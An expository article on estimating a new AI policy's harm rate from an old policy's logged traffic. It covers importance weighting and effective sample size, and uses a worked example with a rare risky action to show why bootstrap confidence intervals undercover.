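# Random-weight bootstraps and confidence intervals for a new AI policy's harm rate estimated from logged traffic

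## Estimating a new policy's harm rate from an old policy's logs

Off-policy evaluation estimates how one decision rule, called a policy, would perform, using records that a different policy produced. Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, define a policy as a probability distribution over actions given a context, which covers search rankings, product recommendations and language-model interfaces. A language model with its settings is a policy because it turns a request into a response, usually with some randomness.

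An operator who wants to replace one AI policy with another would like to know beforehand how often the new one will cause harm. A live test would measure this directly, but *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) describes live evaluation of language models as often costly, risky and hard to carry out safely. The alternative is to reweight the old policy's labelled traffic until it resembles the traffic the new policy would have produced. A few records can end up with enormous weights and largely determine the estimate, so the operator needs an interval around it. The usual way to make one is the bootstrap, which recomputes the estimate on many datasets resampled from the original, with each record equally likely to be drawn. Several "generalized" bootstraps replace this equal-chance resampling with random or unequal weights, in the hope of a more accurate interval.

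### What the log holds, and a running example

The old policy is called the logging policy, and the new one is called the target policy. Each record in a usable log has four fields: the request $X$, the logging policy's action $A$, the probability $\pi_{old}(A \mid X)$ of that action given the request, and a harm label $H$, which is 1 if the action was harmful and 0 if not. A policy's harm rate is the share of requests on which its action is labeled harmful.

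The analyst has some choice in what counts as the action. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) treat a language model's whole response as the action. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) uses a much smaller action, a health coach's choice of tool and conversational style at each turn.

The share of harmful records in the log is the old policy's harm rate. It can be far from the new policy's rate, because harm depends on what a policy does and the two policies act differently. Suppose the log contains 10,000 requests, and let B be a risky action, such as running a command without asking the user first. The old policy almost never takes action B, while the new policy takes it in one request out of twenty. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that none of the probabilities depends on the request.

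| | Action B | Any other action |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy's probability | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |
| New policy's probability | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Probability that harm follows | 20% | 0.1% |
| Expected records in the log | 1 | 9,999 |
| Importance weight (new ÷ old) | 500 | about 0.95 |

The old policy's harm rate is 0.0001 × 0.20 + 0.9999 × 0.001, or about 0.102%. The new policy's is 0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 1.095%, almost eleven times as high. About 91% of the new policy's harm comes from an action that appears in the log only once, on average.

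### The importance weight

The last row of the table holds the correction. The importance weight of a record is

$$w = \frac{\pi_{new}(A \mid X)}{\pi_{old}(A \mid X)}.$$

An action that the new policy takes 500 times as often as the old one counts 500 times. To see why this works, write out the average of $wH$ over the old policy's traffic, with $p(x)$ for the frequency of request $x$:

$$E_{old}[wH] = \sum_x p(x) \sum_a \pi_{old}(a \mid x)\, \frac{\pi_{new}(a \mid x)}{\pi_{old}(a \mid x)}\, E[H \mid x, a].$$

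The old policy's probability cancels, which leaves

$$\sum_x p(x) \sum_a \pi_{new}(a \mid x)\, E[H \mid x, a] = E_{new}[H].$$

The right-hand side is the new policy's harm rate. We don't need to know why an action causes harm, because the two action probabilities are enough.

Replacing the expectation with an average over the $n$ records gives the weighted estimate, IPS (inverse propensity scoring):

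$$\hat V_{IPS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i H_i.$$

IPS is unbiased: over many repeated logs its average equals the true harm rate. Survey statisticians know it as the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. A close relative, which they call the Hájek estimator, divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$. This is the self-normalised estimate, SNIPS:

$$\hat V_{SNIPS} = \frac{\sum_i w_i H_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

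The weights average 1 in expectation, so the two denominators agree in the long run. In any one log they differ, and dividing by the actual sum usually makes the estimate less variable but adds a small bias that shrinks as the log grows. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that adding a constant to every outcome shifts SNIPS by exactly that constant, which does not hold for IPS. The SNIPS estimates of the harmful and harmless rates also add up to 1, whereas the IPS estimates add up to 0.95 in a log of the running example with no B record.

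In the running example, the IPS estimate is unbiased and averages 1.095% across possible logs, but almost no single log gives an estimate close to that. One harmful B record adds 500/10,000, or 5 percentage points, to the estimate, while ten ordinary harms together add about 0.095 points. The expected number of harmful B records is 0.2. About 82% of logs contain none, and their estimates are near 0.1%. About 16% contain one, and their estimates are near 5.1%. The remaining 2% or so contain two or more, and their estimates are 10% or higher.

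Switching estimators hardly helps here. A third estimator subtracts a well-chosen constant from every outcome before weighting and adds it back afterwards. Jeunen and Gupta prove that, in large samples, its mean squared error is no higher than that of SNIPS. In the running example, their variance formulas give a standard error (the standard deviation of an estimate over repeated logs of the same size) of about 2.24 percentage points for IPS, 2.21 for SNIPS and 2.00 for the third estimator with the best constant. Serving 10,000 requests with the new policy itself would give a standard error of 0.10 points.

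### Effective sample size

Analysts usually summarise how uneven the weights are with the effective sample size:

$$ESS = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The ESS equals $n$ when all weights are the same and falls towards 1 when a single record holds nearly all the weight. Real data sets can come close to 1. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) reports an ESS, from 500 held-out cases, of 2.1 for an unmodified language model's policy and 1.0 for two other policies. For one of those two, a single patient carried 499.9 of the 500 units of weight. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), on stroke medication, reports an ESS of 93.6 from 44,894 patients, or 0.21%, when the commonly recommended minimum is 10%. In both studies a case is a sequence of decisions, so its weight is a product of many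 ratios, and the spread of such products grows quickly with the number of ratios.

The effective sample size (ESS) is meant to be the number of samples drawn directly from the target that would give the same variance as the weighted estimate. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) retraces how the usual formula is derived from this definition. The derivation starts from a ratio of two variances that both depend on the outcome, approximates the variance of the self-normalised estimate twice, and drops a remainder term that nobody has shown to be small. The result, $n/(1 + \mathrm{Var}(w))$, does not depend on the outcome, so the same weights can work well for one outcome and very badly for another with the same ESS. The formula also cannot detect an estimator with infinite variance, because it never falls below 1.

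The ESS can be misleading when harm is rare. A log of the running example with one B record has an ESS of about 386, but by the variance definition it is as informative as only about 22 requests served by the new policy. About 37% of logs contain no B records and so hold no information about B, yet their weights are all equal and their ESS is 10,000. The average weight is no better as a warning, since it is 0.95 in those logs instead of 1. A low ESS is therefore good evidence of trouble, but a high one is weak evidence that the estimate is reliable. Landesberg and Narayan found the same asymmetry with language models. Smoothing the weights raised the ESS from under 1% of the log to over 80%, but the weighted estimates still ordered pairs of policies correctly only 47% of the time.

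### When the reweighting is valid

The derivation's first condition is overlap, which means that the old policy must give a nonzero probability to every action the new one might take. If the old policy in the example never took B, IPS would converge to 0.095% however long the log, and we could not tell from the data that it had missed 1 percentage point of harm. Matsouaka and Zhou (2020), in *Causal inference in absence of positivity*, distinguish this structural failure from a random one, in which an action was possible but happens to be missing from the sample. Collecting more data fixes the random failure but not the structural one.

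Overlap is also a matter of degree, and the degree can greatly change how many records an estimate needs. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, simulated a catalogue of 10,000 items and a target policy that picks among the ten best. When the logging policy chose uniformly from the whole catalogue, 100,000 records gave estimates about as accurate as 1,000 records did when it chose among the ten items with the highest noisy predicted reward.

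The recorded probabilities also have to be accurate. Suppose the log in the running example gave B's probability as 1 in 5,000 when it was really 1 in 10,000. The weight would be 250, and the estimate would centre on about 0.6% instead of 1.095%. Some logs don't include probabilities. In the health-coaching study, the analysts had to fit classifiers to estimate how likely the system was to choose each tool and style.

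There must also be no unrecorded cause of both the action and the harm. Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, retell a standard example from medicine. Open surgery for kidney stones succeeded in 78% of cases and a less invasive procedure in 83%, yet surgery did better on both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). Doctors had sent the easier cases to the less invasive procedure, so an analyst without the stone sizes would pick the worse treatment. The same problem can occur in language-model logs when users choose the model. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, give the example of a reader who likes concise prose, picks a model known for it and then rates its summaries more kindly. In coding, the difficulty of a repository can affect both which assistant a developer calls and whether the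 patch works. The problem does not arise if the policy draws the action at random, using only what the request field records.

The algebra also assumes that the mix of requests, $p(x)$, and the expected harm of a given action on a given request, $E[H \mid x, a]$, are the same under both policies. This assumption fails if users change their behaviour in response to the new policy, and no weight corrects for that.

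When these conditions hold, reweighting can work very well. Bottou and colleagues tested it on the Bing search engine, where a threshold called the reserve decides which advertisements appear prominently. For five weeks they multiplied the reserves by a random factor, mostly between 0.52 and 1.74, and logged 22 million result pages. They used that log to estimate what lower reserves would have done, and the estimates closely matched the results from a second slice of traffic in which reserves were actually about 18% lower. But the experimenters had randomized the reserves in advance to create the overlap, and the new setting lay well inside the range they had explored.

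### The same device in medicine

Much of the literature on bootstrapping weighted estimates is about studies of patients, where the weighting is called inverse probability of treatment weighting (IPTW). The treatment corresponds to the action, and the propensity score, a patient's probability of treatment given their recorded characteristics, corresponds to the logging probability. Each patient is weighted by 1 divided by the probability of the treatment they received, so a treated patient who had a 2% chance of treatment counts 50 times.

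This is the importance weight for the new policy "treat everyone". That policy treats with probability 1, so $w$ is 1 over the propensity score for treated patients and 0 for the rest, and the average of $wH$ estimates the average outcome if the whole population had been treated. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the same identity as $E[Y(1)] = E[WAY]$, where $Y$ is the outcome and $A$ is 1 for treated patients. Medical papers call overlap "positivity" and the absence of unrecorded common causes "no unmeasured confounding". A hospital usually has to estimate the propensity score, whereas the operator of a randomised AI policy can record the probability of each choice when the policy makes it.

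### Coverage, honesty and the upper limit

A confidence interval is a range computed from the data, and its coverage is the share of repeated data sets in which the range contains the true value. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) requires a 95% interval to have at least 95% coverage for all possible values of the unknown quantities. Higher coverage is acceptable but wasteful. A single log isn't enough to measure coverage, so researchers simulate thousands of data sets from a process whose true value they know and count how often the interval contains that value.

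Many intervals meet the requirement only in a weaker sense. Kuchibhotla, Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2022), in *Median Regularity and Honest Inference*, distinguish pointwise from uniform validity. A pointwise valid interval reaches its stated coverage for each fixed data-generating process once the sample is large enough, but the sample size needed may vary without limit across processes. Uniform validity requires one sample size that works for all of them. In the running example, ten million requests would yield about 1,000 B records and a well-behaved estimate. But an old policy that took B once in ten million requests would again leave about one B record in a log of that size. For any log size, some possible old policy takes B rarely enough to cause the same problem.

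Intervals that hold up across the whole range are called honest, after Li (1989), in *Honest Confidence Regions for Nonparametric Regression*. In the finite-sample form that Armstrong and Kolesár (2017), in *Finite-Sample Optimal Estimation and Inference on Average Treatment Effects Under Unconfoundedness*, use, an interval $C$ for the harm rate $V$ is honest over a class $\mathcal{P}$ of possible situations if

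$$\inf_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \Pr_P\left(V(P) \in C\right) \ge 1 - \alpha,$$

where $1-\alpha$ is the stated level. The worst case in the class sets the coverage, at the sample size the analyst really has. The class has to be explicit, because for the mean of a completely unrestricted distribution, as Kuchibhotla and colleagues recall, no informative interval of this kind exists. A cap on the weights is one way to restrict it.

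For a release decision, the upper end of the interval matters far more than the lower end, because an upper limit that is too low puts a harmful policy in front of users, while one that is too high causes a delay or a further test. Suppose an operator will ship the new policy if its harm rate is below 0.5%. An operator who relied on the IPS estimate alone would approve the policy in the running example in about 82% of logs, although its true rate is more than twice that threshold. The operator needs an upper limit that is at or above the true harm rate in at least 95% of repeated logs. *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (2020) applies the same reasoning to rewards and ranks candidate policies by a high-probability *lower* bound on their value instead of by the estimate.

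### The ordinary bootstrap

If the operator could collect thousands of fresh logs, the spread of the estimates would show directly how far to trust any one of them. There is only one log, so the bootstrap treats it as a stand-in for the whole population of traffic and draws new logs from it. In the form that Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, sets out, applied to a weighted harm rate, the procedure is:

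1. Compute the estimate, IPS or SNIPS, on the $n$ records of the log.
2. Draw $n$ records from the log with replacement, each record equally likely at every draw. A record keeps its weight and its harm label. Some records will appear several times and others not at all.
3. Compute the same estimate on this resample.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. Hesterberg considers 1,000 repetitions adequate for a rough answer and advises 10,000 or more where accuracy matters.
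5. Take the standard deviation of the resampled estimates as the bootstrap standard error. The range of their middle 95% is the percentile interval, and their 95th percentile can serve as a one-sided upper limit.

The resampled estimates centre on the estimate from the log rather than on the true harm rate, so the bootstrap can indicate how precise the estimate is but cannot improve it. More repetitions reduce the noise from resampling but add no information about the traffic. Hesterberg also warns that the bootstrap may work poorly when a statistic depends on a small number of observations. In the running example, the estimate depends mainly on whether the log happens to contain one harmful B record.

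## Why the ordinary bootstrap understates the variance

An operator can work out the bootstrap standard error of the weighted estimate without drawing a single resample. Write $Z_i = w_i H_i$ for the weighted harm of record $i$. Each draw from the log picks one of the $n$ values $Z_i$ with equal probability, so it has mean $\bar Z$, which is the IPS estimate itself, and variance $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (Z_i - \bar Z)^2$. A resample averages $n$ independent draws, which divides the variance by $n$:

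$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}_{boot}\left(\hat V_{IPS}\right) = \frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(Z_i - \bar Z\right)^2\right].$$

This is the sample variance of $wH$ divided by $n$, the textbook formula for the squared standard error of a mean. Thousands of resamples only approximate it. They also approximate the shape of the bootstrap distribution, which the percentile interval uses, but that shape comes from the same $n$ values.

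### Right on average, wrong in most logs

The true variance of IPS is $\mathrm{Var}(wH)/n$. A harm label is 0 or 1, so $H^2 = H$ and

$$\mathrm{Var}(wH) = E_{old}[w^2H] - V^2,$$

where $V$ is the new policy's harm rate. One of the two factors $w$ turns the average over old traffic into an average over new traffic, by the same cancellation that makes IPS unbiased. So $E_{old}[w \cdot wH] = E_{new}[wH]$, which equals the harm rate times the mean weight of the harmful records that the new policy would produce. Writing $\bar w_{harm}$ for that mean weight gives

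$$\mathrm{Var}\left(\hat V_{IPS}\right) = \frac{V\,\bar w_{harm} - V^2}{n}.$$

If the two policies are identical, every weight is 1 and the formula reduces to $V(1-V)/n$, the variance of an ordinary proportion. In the running example, $\bar w_{harm}$ is about 457, because action B causes 91% of the new policy's harm and has a weight of 500. The true standard error is then $\sqrt{(0.01095 \times 457 - 0.00012)/10{,}000}$, or 2.24 percentage points.

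Averaged over repeated logs, the bootstrap variance is $(1 - 1/n)$ times the true variance. With 10,000 records that is a shortfall of 0.01%, so on average the bootstrap hardly understates the variance at all. The trouble is that the average mixes a few huge values with a great many tiny ones. The operator has one log and gets one of those values, which depends almost entirely on how many harmful B records the log contains:

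| Harmful B records | Share of logs | IPS estimate | Bootstrap standard error | 95% interval | Contains 1.095%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.9% | 0.095% | 0.03 points | 0.04% to 0.15% | No |
| 1 | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.0 points | −4.7% to 14.9% | Yes |
| 2 | 1.6% | 10.1% | 7.1 points | −3.8% to 24.0% | Yes |
| 3 | 0.1% | 15.1% | 8.7 points | −1.9% to 32.1% | Yes |

The average of the squared standard errors in the table, weighted by their shares, is 5.0, or 2.24 squared. But no log produces a standard error near 2.24. About 82% of logs give one that is 75 times too small, and nearly all the rest give one that is more than twice too large. The intervals, which are the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, contain the true harm rate in about 18% of logs instead of 95%. Even in those logs, an interval that runs from below zero to 15% barely narrows down the harm rate for the operator.

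Whether a percentile interval covers the true harm rate depends on whether the log contains a harmful B record. When the log has one, about 37% of the resamples omit it and the rest include it once or more, so the interval runs from about 0.05% to 15% and covers the true rate. When the log has none, no resample can contain one, so the interval misses the true rate. The same is true of SNIPS.

In the 82% of logs without a harmful B record, the bootstrap's one-sided 95% upper limit is about 0.15%, well below the operator's threshold of 0.5%. The operator would therefore mistakenly approve the new policy for the same logs as before, even after checking the confidence limit.

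### Unseen records and skew

The example mixes two problems, which can be distinguished in longer logs. Harmful B records occur at a rate of 1 in 50,000, and the table below shows how the normal 95% interval changes as the log grows.

| Records in the log | Expected harmful B records | No harmful B record, interval too low | Some harmful B records, interval still too low | Interval too high | Coverage |
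|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 81.9% | 0% | 0% | 18.1% |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13.5% | 0% | 0.1% | 86.4% |
| 250,000 | 5 | 0.7% | 11.8% | 0.5% | 87.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 0% | 4.3% | 1.3% | 94.4% |

With 10,000 or 100,000 records, nearly every failure happens because the log contains no example of the event that matters. Resampling cannot fix this, since a resample contains only what is in the log. To cover the true harm rate in such a log, an interval has to use information other than the harm labels, such as an upper limit on the weights.

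With 250,000 records, almost every log contains harmful B records, yet coverage is hardly better, now because skew makes the estimate and its standard error rise and fall together. A log of this size is expected to contain five harmful B records, each of which adds 0.2 percentage points to the estimate. If it contains only two, the estimate is about 0.5%, which is 0.6 points below the true rate, and the interval misses because it extends only 0.55 points on either side. If it contains eight, the estimate is 0.6 points too high, but the interval extends 1.1 points and covers the true rate. Most misses therefore occur when the estimate is too low. Even at a million records, the one-sided 95% upper limit covers the true harm rate only about 93% of the time.

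A lower bound on the old policy's probabilities guarantees an accurate confidence interval only once the sample is large enough. *Adaptive normalization for IPW estimation* (Khan and Ugander, 2021) proves that weighted estimates become normally distributed in large samples when every probability is at least some constant $\delta$. How large the sample must be depends on $\delta$. The paper includes an example with ten units, all with outcome 1. Nine have an even chance of appearing in the data, and one has a chance of 1 in 100,000. The weighted estimate of the mean is about 1 when the rare unit is absent and about 10,000 when it is present. The example meets the condition with $\delta$ = 0.00001, but a normal interval computed from any small sample would be worthless.

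### When the variance is infinite

If the weights have no upper limit, $V\,\bar w_{harm}$ can be infinite, and then the true variance is infinite too. This can happen when the logging probability varies from request to request and comes arbitrarily close to zero, but not in the running example, where no weight exceeds 500. *Estimating Quantile Treatments Without Strict Overlap* (Avella Medina, Davis and Samorodnitsky, 2025) describes the boundary between finite and infinite variance with one number, $\gamma$. Suppose the share of requests with a logging probability below $t$ shrinks like $t^{\gamma - 1}$ as $t$ goes to zero. If $\gamma$ is above 2, the weighted outcomes have finite variance and the usual normal theory applies. If $\gamma$ is between 1 and 2, they typically have a finite mean but an infinite variance.

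When $\gamma = 1.5$, the share of cases with propensities below $t$ shrinks like $\sqrt t$. If one case in ten has a propensity below 1%, then about one in a hundred has a propensity below 0.01%. The error of the estimate shrinks roughly like $n^{-1/3}$ instead of $n^{-1/2}$, so cutting it tenfold takes a thousand times as many records instead of a hundred. The errors also follow a heavy-tailed "stable" distribution instead of a normal one, because the sum includes very large terms. According to Avella Medina and colleagues, Ma and Wang proved this in 2020 for the weighted mean, and Heiler and Kazak proved a similar result in 2021 for its self-normalised version.

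The ordinary bootstrap fails here however long the log is. Athreya (1987), in *Bootstrap of the Mean in the Infinite Variance Case*, showed that when the variance is infinite, the bootstrap distribution of the mean converges to a random limit rather than to the stable distribution that the real errors follow. Two operators with very large logs of the same traffic would therefore get bootstrap distributions of different shapes and widths, and collecting more records would not make them agree.

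When the variance is infinite, the largest few records account for a substantial share of the total error at every sample size, whereas with finite variance the effect of any single record vanishes as the log grows. A resample omits the largest record with probability about 37%, includes it once with about the same probability, and otherwise includes it two or more times. The spread of the resampled estimates therefore depends on how large that record happens to be in this particular log. *On the Bootstrap of the Sample Mean in the Infinite Variance Case* (Knight, 1989) gives another proof of Athreya's result, using a large-sample description of the bootstrap distribution. *Asymptotic Properties of the Bootstrap for Heavy-Tailed Distributions* (Hall, 1990) shows more generally that when the bootstrap distribution doesn't converge in probability, a small number of extreme values determine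 how it behaves.

*Necessary Conditions for the Bootstrap of the Mean* (1989) proves that even a very mild form of the bootstrap can work with probability 1 only if the variance is finite. Success in probability is a weaker condition, but it still requires the normalised sum to have a normal limit, which a few borderline distributions with infinite variance allow. The known repairs change the resampling. One is to draw fewer records than the log holds, which can restore the right limit. Arcones and Giné (1989) studied this in *The bootstrap of the mean with arbitrary bootstrap sample size*.

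How far coverage falls below 95% depends on the shape of the data. Cavaliere, Georgiev and Taylor (2011), in *Wild Bootstrap of the Sample Mean in the Infinite Variance Case*, simulated 50,000 samples at each of several sizes from symmetric stable distributions. With the heaviest tails they tried, for which even the mean doesn't exist, the ordinary bootstrap's 95% intervals covered the centre 87.7% of the time with 20 observations and 89.3% with 500. The shortfall is moderate and barely shrinks with more data. But symmetric data are a favourable case, because extreme values occur with both signs and any of them widens the interval. Weighted harms are never negative, so a log without extreme values gives an estimate that is too low as well as an interval that is too narrow, and coverage can fall much further.

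An operator can't detect infinite variance from the bootstrap's output, because a finite log has a finite sample variance and the procedure always returns a number. In practice, a very large finite variance can cause the same problem. The running example has finite variance, but with 10,000 records a single record determines both the estimate and its standard error, as Hall describes.

### Error in estimated propensities

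A third source of undercoverage is present when the analyst has to estimate the logging probabilities, as in the medical studies that supply most of the simulation evidence. If the analyst fits a propensity model once and then resamples the records with the resulting weights attached, the intervals don't reflect how much the weights would change in another sample.

In large samples, treating fitted propensities as known usually makes the intervals too wide. Suppose sicker patients happen to be over-represented among the treated in one sample. A model fitted to that sample gives them somewhat higher propensities, which lowers their weights and corrects part of the imbalance. Fitted propensities can therefore give a less variable estimate of an average treatment effect than the true ones do, and an analyst who treats them as known ignores this reduction in variance. In small samples, the intervals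 can instead be too narrow.

Austin (2022), in *Bootstrap vs asymptotic variance estimation when using propensity score weighting*, used simulated patients to test a bootstrap that refits the propensity model in each resample. Ten characteristics affected both the patients' treatment and their outcome. Austin combined five sample sizes, from 250 to 10,000, with nine treatment rates, from 10% to 90%, and drew 1,000 data sets for each of the 45 combinations. For each data set, Austin drew 200 resamples and built a normal interval from the bootstrap standard error. Austin compared this method with the "sandwich" standard error, a large-sample formula that also accounts for fitting the propensity model.

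The main measure was the average reported standard error divided by the actual standard deviation of the estimates, so the ideal value is 1. In the running example, this ratio is about 0.43, because the bootstrap standard errors average 0.97 points and the true standard deviation is 2.24. For IPTW with 1,000 patients or fewer, the bootstrap's ratio was closer to 1 than the sandwich formula's, and with 5,000 or more the two methods were about equally accurate. Both ratios tended to fall below 1 except in large samples where about half the patients received the treatment. When the treatment was very rare or very common and the sample was small or moderate, both methods' intervals contained the true value significantly less than 95% of the time, though the bootstrap's coverage was better.

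A high effective sample size did not mean good coverage. For a given number of patients, the effective sample size was highest at the extreme treatment rates, where coverage was worst. Austin suspects that the poor coverage was caused by imbalance in patient characteristics that remained after weighting, since this imbalance appeared in the same scenarios.

Austin also varied the overlap directly, with 1,000 patients, half of them treated. Austin measured overlap with the c-statistic, the probability that a randomly chosen treated patient has a higher propensity than a randomly chosen untreated one. It is 0.5 when the groups look alike and 1 when they don't overlap at all. The c-statistic ranged from 0.64 to 0.87, and from about 0.85 upwards the standard errors were too small and coverage fell below 95%. Refitting the model in every resample reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Austin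 cites an earlier study of survival times by Mao and colleagues, in which the bootstrap was about right with good overlap and too optimistic with poor overlap.

Discarding patients with propensities below 2% or above 98% brought the standard errors close to the truth and restored 95% coverage. But Austin shows these results for a treatment that helps every patient equally, so the effect is the same whichever patients remain. Harm from an AI policy is unlikely to be so uniform. In the running example, discarding requests on which the old policy took action B would remove the records in which most of the new policy's harm appears.

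Zhang, O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Variance and Confidence Interval Estimation in Small-Sample Propensity Score Analyses*, extended Austin's design to samples of 100 to 1,000 patients. They varied both the treatment rate and the outcome rate among the untreated from 10% to 50%. Each of their 160 scenarios had 10,000 simulated data sets, with 1,000 resamples of each. This design let them separate the choice between the bootstrap and the sandwich formula from the choice between refitting the propensity model and treating it as fixed.

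- **With refitting**, the bootstrap's standard errors were somewhat too large in small samples and approached the truth as the sample grew. Its coverage started above 95% and came down towards it.
- **The sandwich formula that allows for fitting** did worst. With 10% of patients treated, its intervals often covered less than 85% of the time even with 1,000 patients.
- **With fixed propensities**, the bootstrap and the sandwich formula gave similar answers. Both were usually too optimistic in small samples and too cautious in large ones.

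Percentile intervals also did better than normal intervals built from the same resamples, especially when few patients received the treatment. Zhang and colleagues recommend refitting the propensity model in every resample and using the percentile interval.

The bootstrap does better than the sandwich formula here, although both allow for the fitting of the propensities. The formula takes the variance with known propensities and subtracts the gain from fitting them, using a large-sample approximation. With ten characteristics and perhaps 20 treated patients, the fitted model is unstable, but the formula still subtracts the full gain. A bootstrap that refits the model in each resample includes the effect of this instability, because some resamples produce extreme fitted propensities and hence extreme weights, which affect the spread of the estimates. Refitting probably also explains why the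 bootstrap errs on the cautious side in the smallest samples, since a resample contains repeated patients and is even easier to overfit than the original data.

This result doesn't help in the running example, because an operator who recorded the probabilities of a randomised policy has no propensity model to refit, and so loses the advantage that the bootstrap had in these simulations. With known weights, the bootstrap variance of IPS equals the variance from the usual formula. The simulated patients also had, on average, at least a 10% chance of treatment, compared with 0.01% for action B. Zhang and colleagues left out the combinations of small samples and low treatment rates in which the propensity model often failed to fit. They also held the share of treated patients fixed in every sample, so no data set could lack treated patients by chance.

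### Bootstraps in off-policy evaluation

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where policies choose a series of actions in pursuit of a reward, have bootstrapped off-policy estimates since at least 2015. Their logs consist of episodes, each a complete sequence of situations, actions and rewards. Thomas and colleagues bootstrapped importance-weighted rewards that year, and *Bootstrapping with Models* (Hanna, Stone and Niekum, 2016) reports that this needed about a tenth as much data as bounds with a strict guarantee.

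Hanna and colleagues tried two methods to reduce the data requirement further. One learns a model of the environment from the log and simulates the new policy in it. The other keeps the importance weights but uses the learned model to reduce their variance. They tested 95% lower limits on the new policy's reward in two simulated tasks, driving an underpowered car up a hill and steering around cliffs. The limits exceeded the true value about 5% of the time or less, except when the log held only two episodes or so. They repeated each test 400 times in the car task and 100 times in the cliff task, so a 5% error rate in the cliff task is uncertain by about two percentage points either way. They call such intervals "semi-safe" because the bootstrap only approximates the permitted error rate, with no guarantee for a finite sample.

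In *Statistical Bootstrapping for Uncertainty Estimation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, Kostrikov and Nachum (2020) prove that bootstrap intervals for estimates from learned models become correct in large samples if rewards are bounded and every situation and action that the new policy can reach has more than some fixed minimum probability in the data. A cap on the ratio of the two policies' probabilities isn't enough for their proof. They consider the weighted estimate a simple case, since it is an ordinary mean. For a finite log, they expect the intervals to be too narrow, and they give the extreme example of a log with one record, where every resample is identical and the interval is a single point.

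The paper's test on Frozen Lake, a small grid world, supports this. The old policy was the new one with 20% random actions mixed in. Over 200 simulated logs, coverage came close to its target as the logs grew, but fell far short with fewer than 50 episodes. Adding copies of the records with slightly higher and slightly lower rewards fixed the shortfall in small logs but made the intervals a little too wide. The other methods tested, including the bootstrap of the weighted estimate, mostly had coverage that was far too low or far too high.

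That remedy would help little when harm is rare. Kostrikov and Nachum shift the rewards by a quarter of their standard deviation in the log. In the running example, harm labels vary very little in a log with no B records, so the same method would widen the standard error by only about 2%, but the standard error needs to be 75 times as large.

*Bootstrapping Fitted Q-Evaluation for Off-Policy Inference* (Hao, Ji and colleagues, 2021) studies a method that estimates the future reward of each action by regression, working backwards from the last step. The paper proves that the method's bootstrap distribution converges to the correct one when the regression can represent the rewards and values and the log varies enough to fit it. In a grid world with cliffs, the 90% intervals approached 90% coverage as the number of episodes grew, and they were much narrower than guaranteed bounds. With only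 10 episodes, the intervals contained the true value less than 90% of the time, and the paper recommends using more than 50.

Hao and colleagues also found that resampling whole episodes closely reproduced the true distribution of errors, while resampling individual steps gave an irregular and wrong distribution, because steps within an episode depend on each other. Similarly, when one conversation contributes many records to an AI log, the operator should resample conversations, because treating each turn as independent would misstate the uncertainty.

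In these successes, the old policy was the new policy itself, a noisier version of it, or one that chose uniformly among three actions, so the log contained many of the actions that the new policy takes. The log in the running example does not. Fifty episodes can be enough under the first condition, but 10,000 records are too few when only one in 50,000 shows the main source of harm. A minimum number of records or episodes is therefore not a safeguard unless the operator also knows how many of them are informative about the new policy's harm rate.

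Another difference is that Hanna and colleagues wanted a lower limit on reward, whereas the operator needs an upper limit on harm. They rescaled all returns to lie between 0 and 1, so that the worst outcome counted as 0. When heavily weighted records are missing from a log, the weighted estimate then tends to be too low, which is safe for a lower limit. In their preliminary experiments without rescaling, bootstrapping the weighted estimate produced overconfident limits. For a harm label, 0 is the best outcome. Missing records again tend to make the estimate too low, which is dangerous for an upper limit because the limit may then understate the harm rate.

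An operator could copy the rescaling by estimating the harmless rate, with $1 - H$ in place of $H$, and subtracting its lower limit from 1. If a log in the running example has no B records, its weights add up to only 95% of its size, so the IPS estimate of the harmless rate is about 94.9%. The upper limit on harm is then about 5.1%, as if every missing B action were harmful. With percentile limits, this method covers the true harm rate in about 95% of logs. But 5.1% is ten times the operator's threshold, and the method achieves this coverage mainly by setting limits so high that they almost never permit a release.

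Self-normalising removes even this protection, since the SNIPS estimates of the harmful and harmless rates always add up to 1. Hanna and colleagues warn that self-normalised estimates from small logs are biased towards the old policy's performance, which makes a lower limit on reward too high if the old policy is the better one. This happens in the running example, where most logs give a SNIPS harm rate of about 0.1%, the old policy's rate, with a narrow bootstrap interval around it.

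## Bootstraps that give every record a random weight

Drawing a bootstrap resample is equivalent to keeping the full log and giving each record a random weight equal to the number of times it was drawn. The weights don't have to be whole numbers. In most of statistics, a "generalized bootstrap" is any procedure that recomputes an estimate on the full data under random record weights. Chatterjee and Bose (2005), in *Generalized Bootstrap for Estimating Equations*, use the term this way for estimates that solve an equation with one term per record, such as averages and regression coefficients. They multiply each term by a random weight and solve the equation again. Different weight distributions reproduce the ordinary bootstrap, the Bayesian bootstrap and the jackknife, which leaves out one or more records at a time.

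*Bootstrap Methods for Surveys*, a guide to the R package svrep, explains a version for survey data, the "generalized survey bootstrap" of Bertail and Combris. The analyst picks a textbook variance formula that suits the sampling design, then draws random weights with mean 1 and a covariance matrix taken from that formula. On average, the bootstrap variance of a total equals the value the formula gives. The random weights are a way to compute a variance estimate from the data, and they add no information to it.

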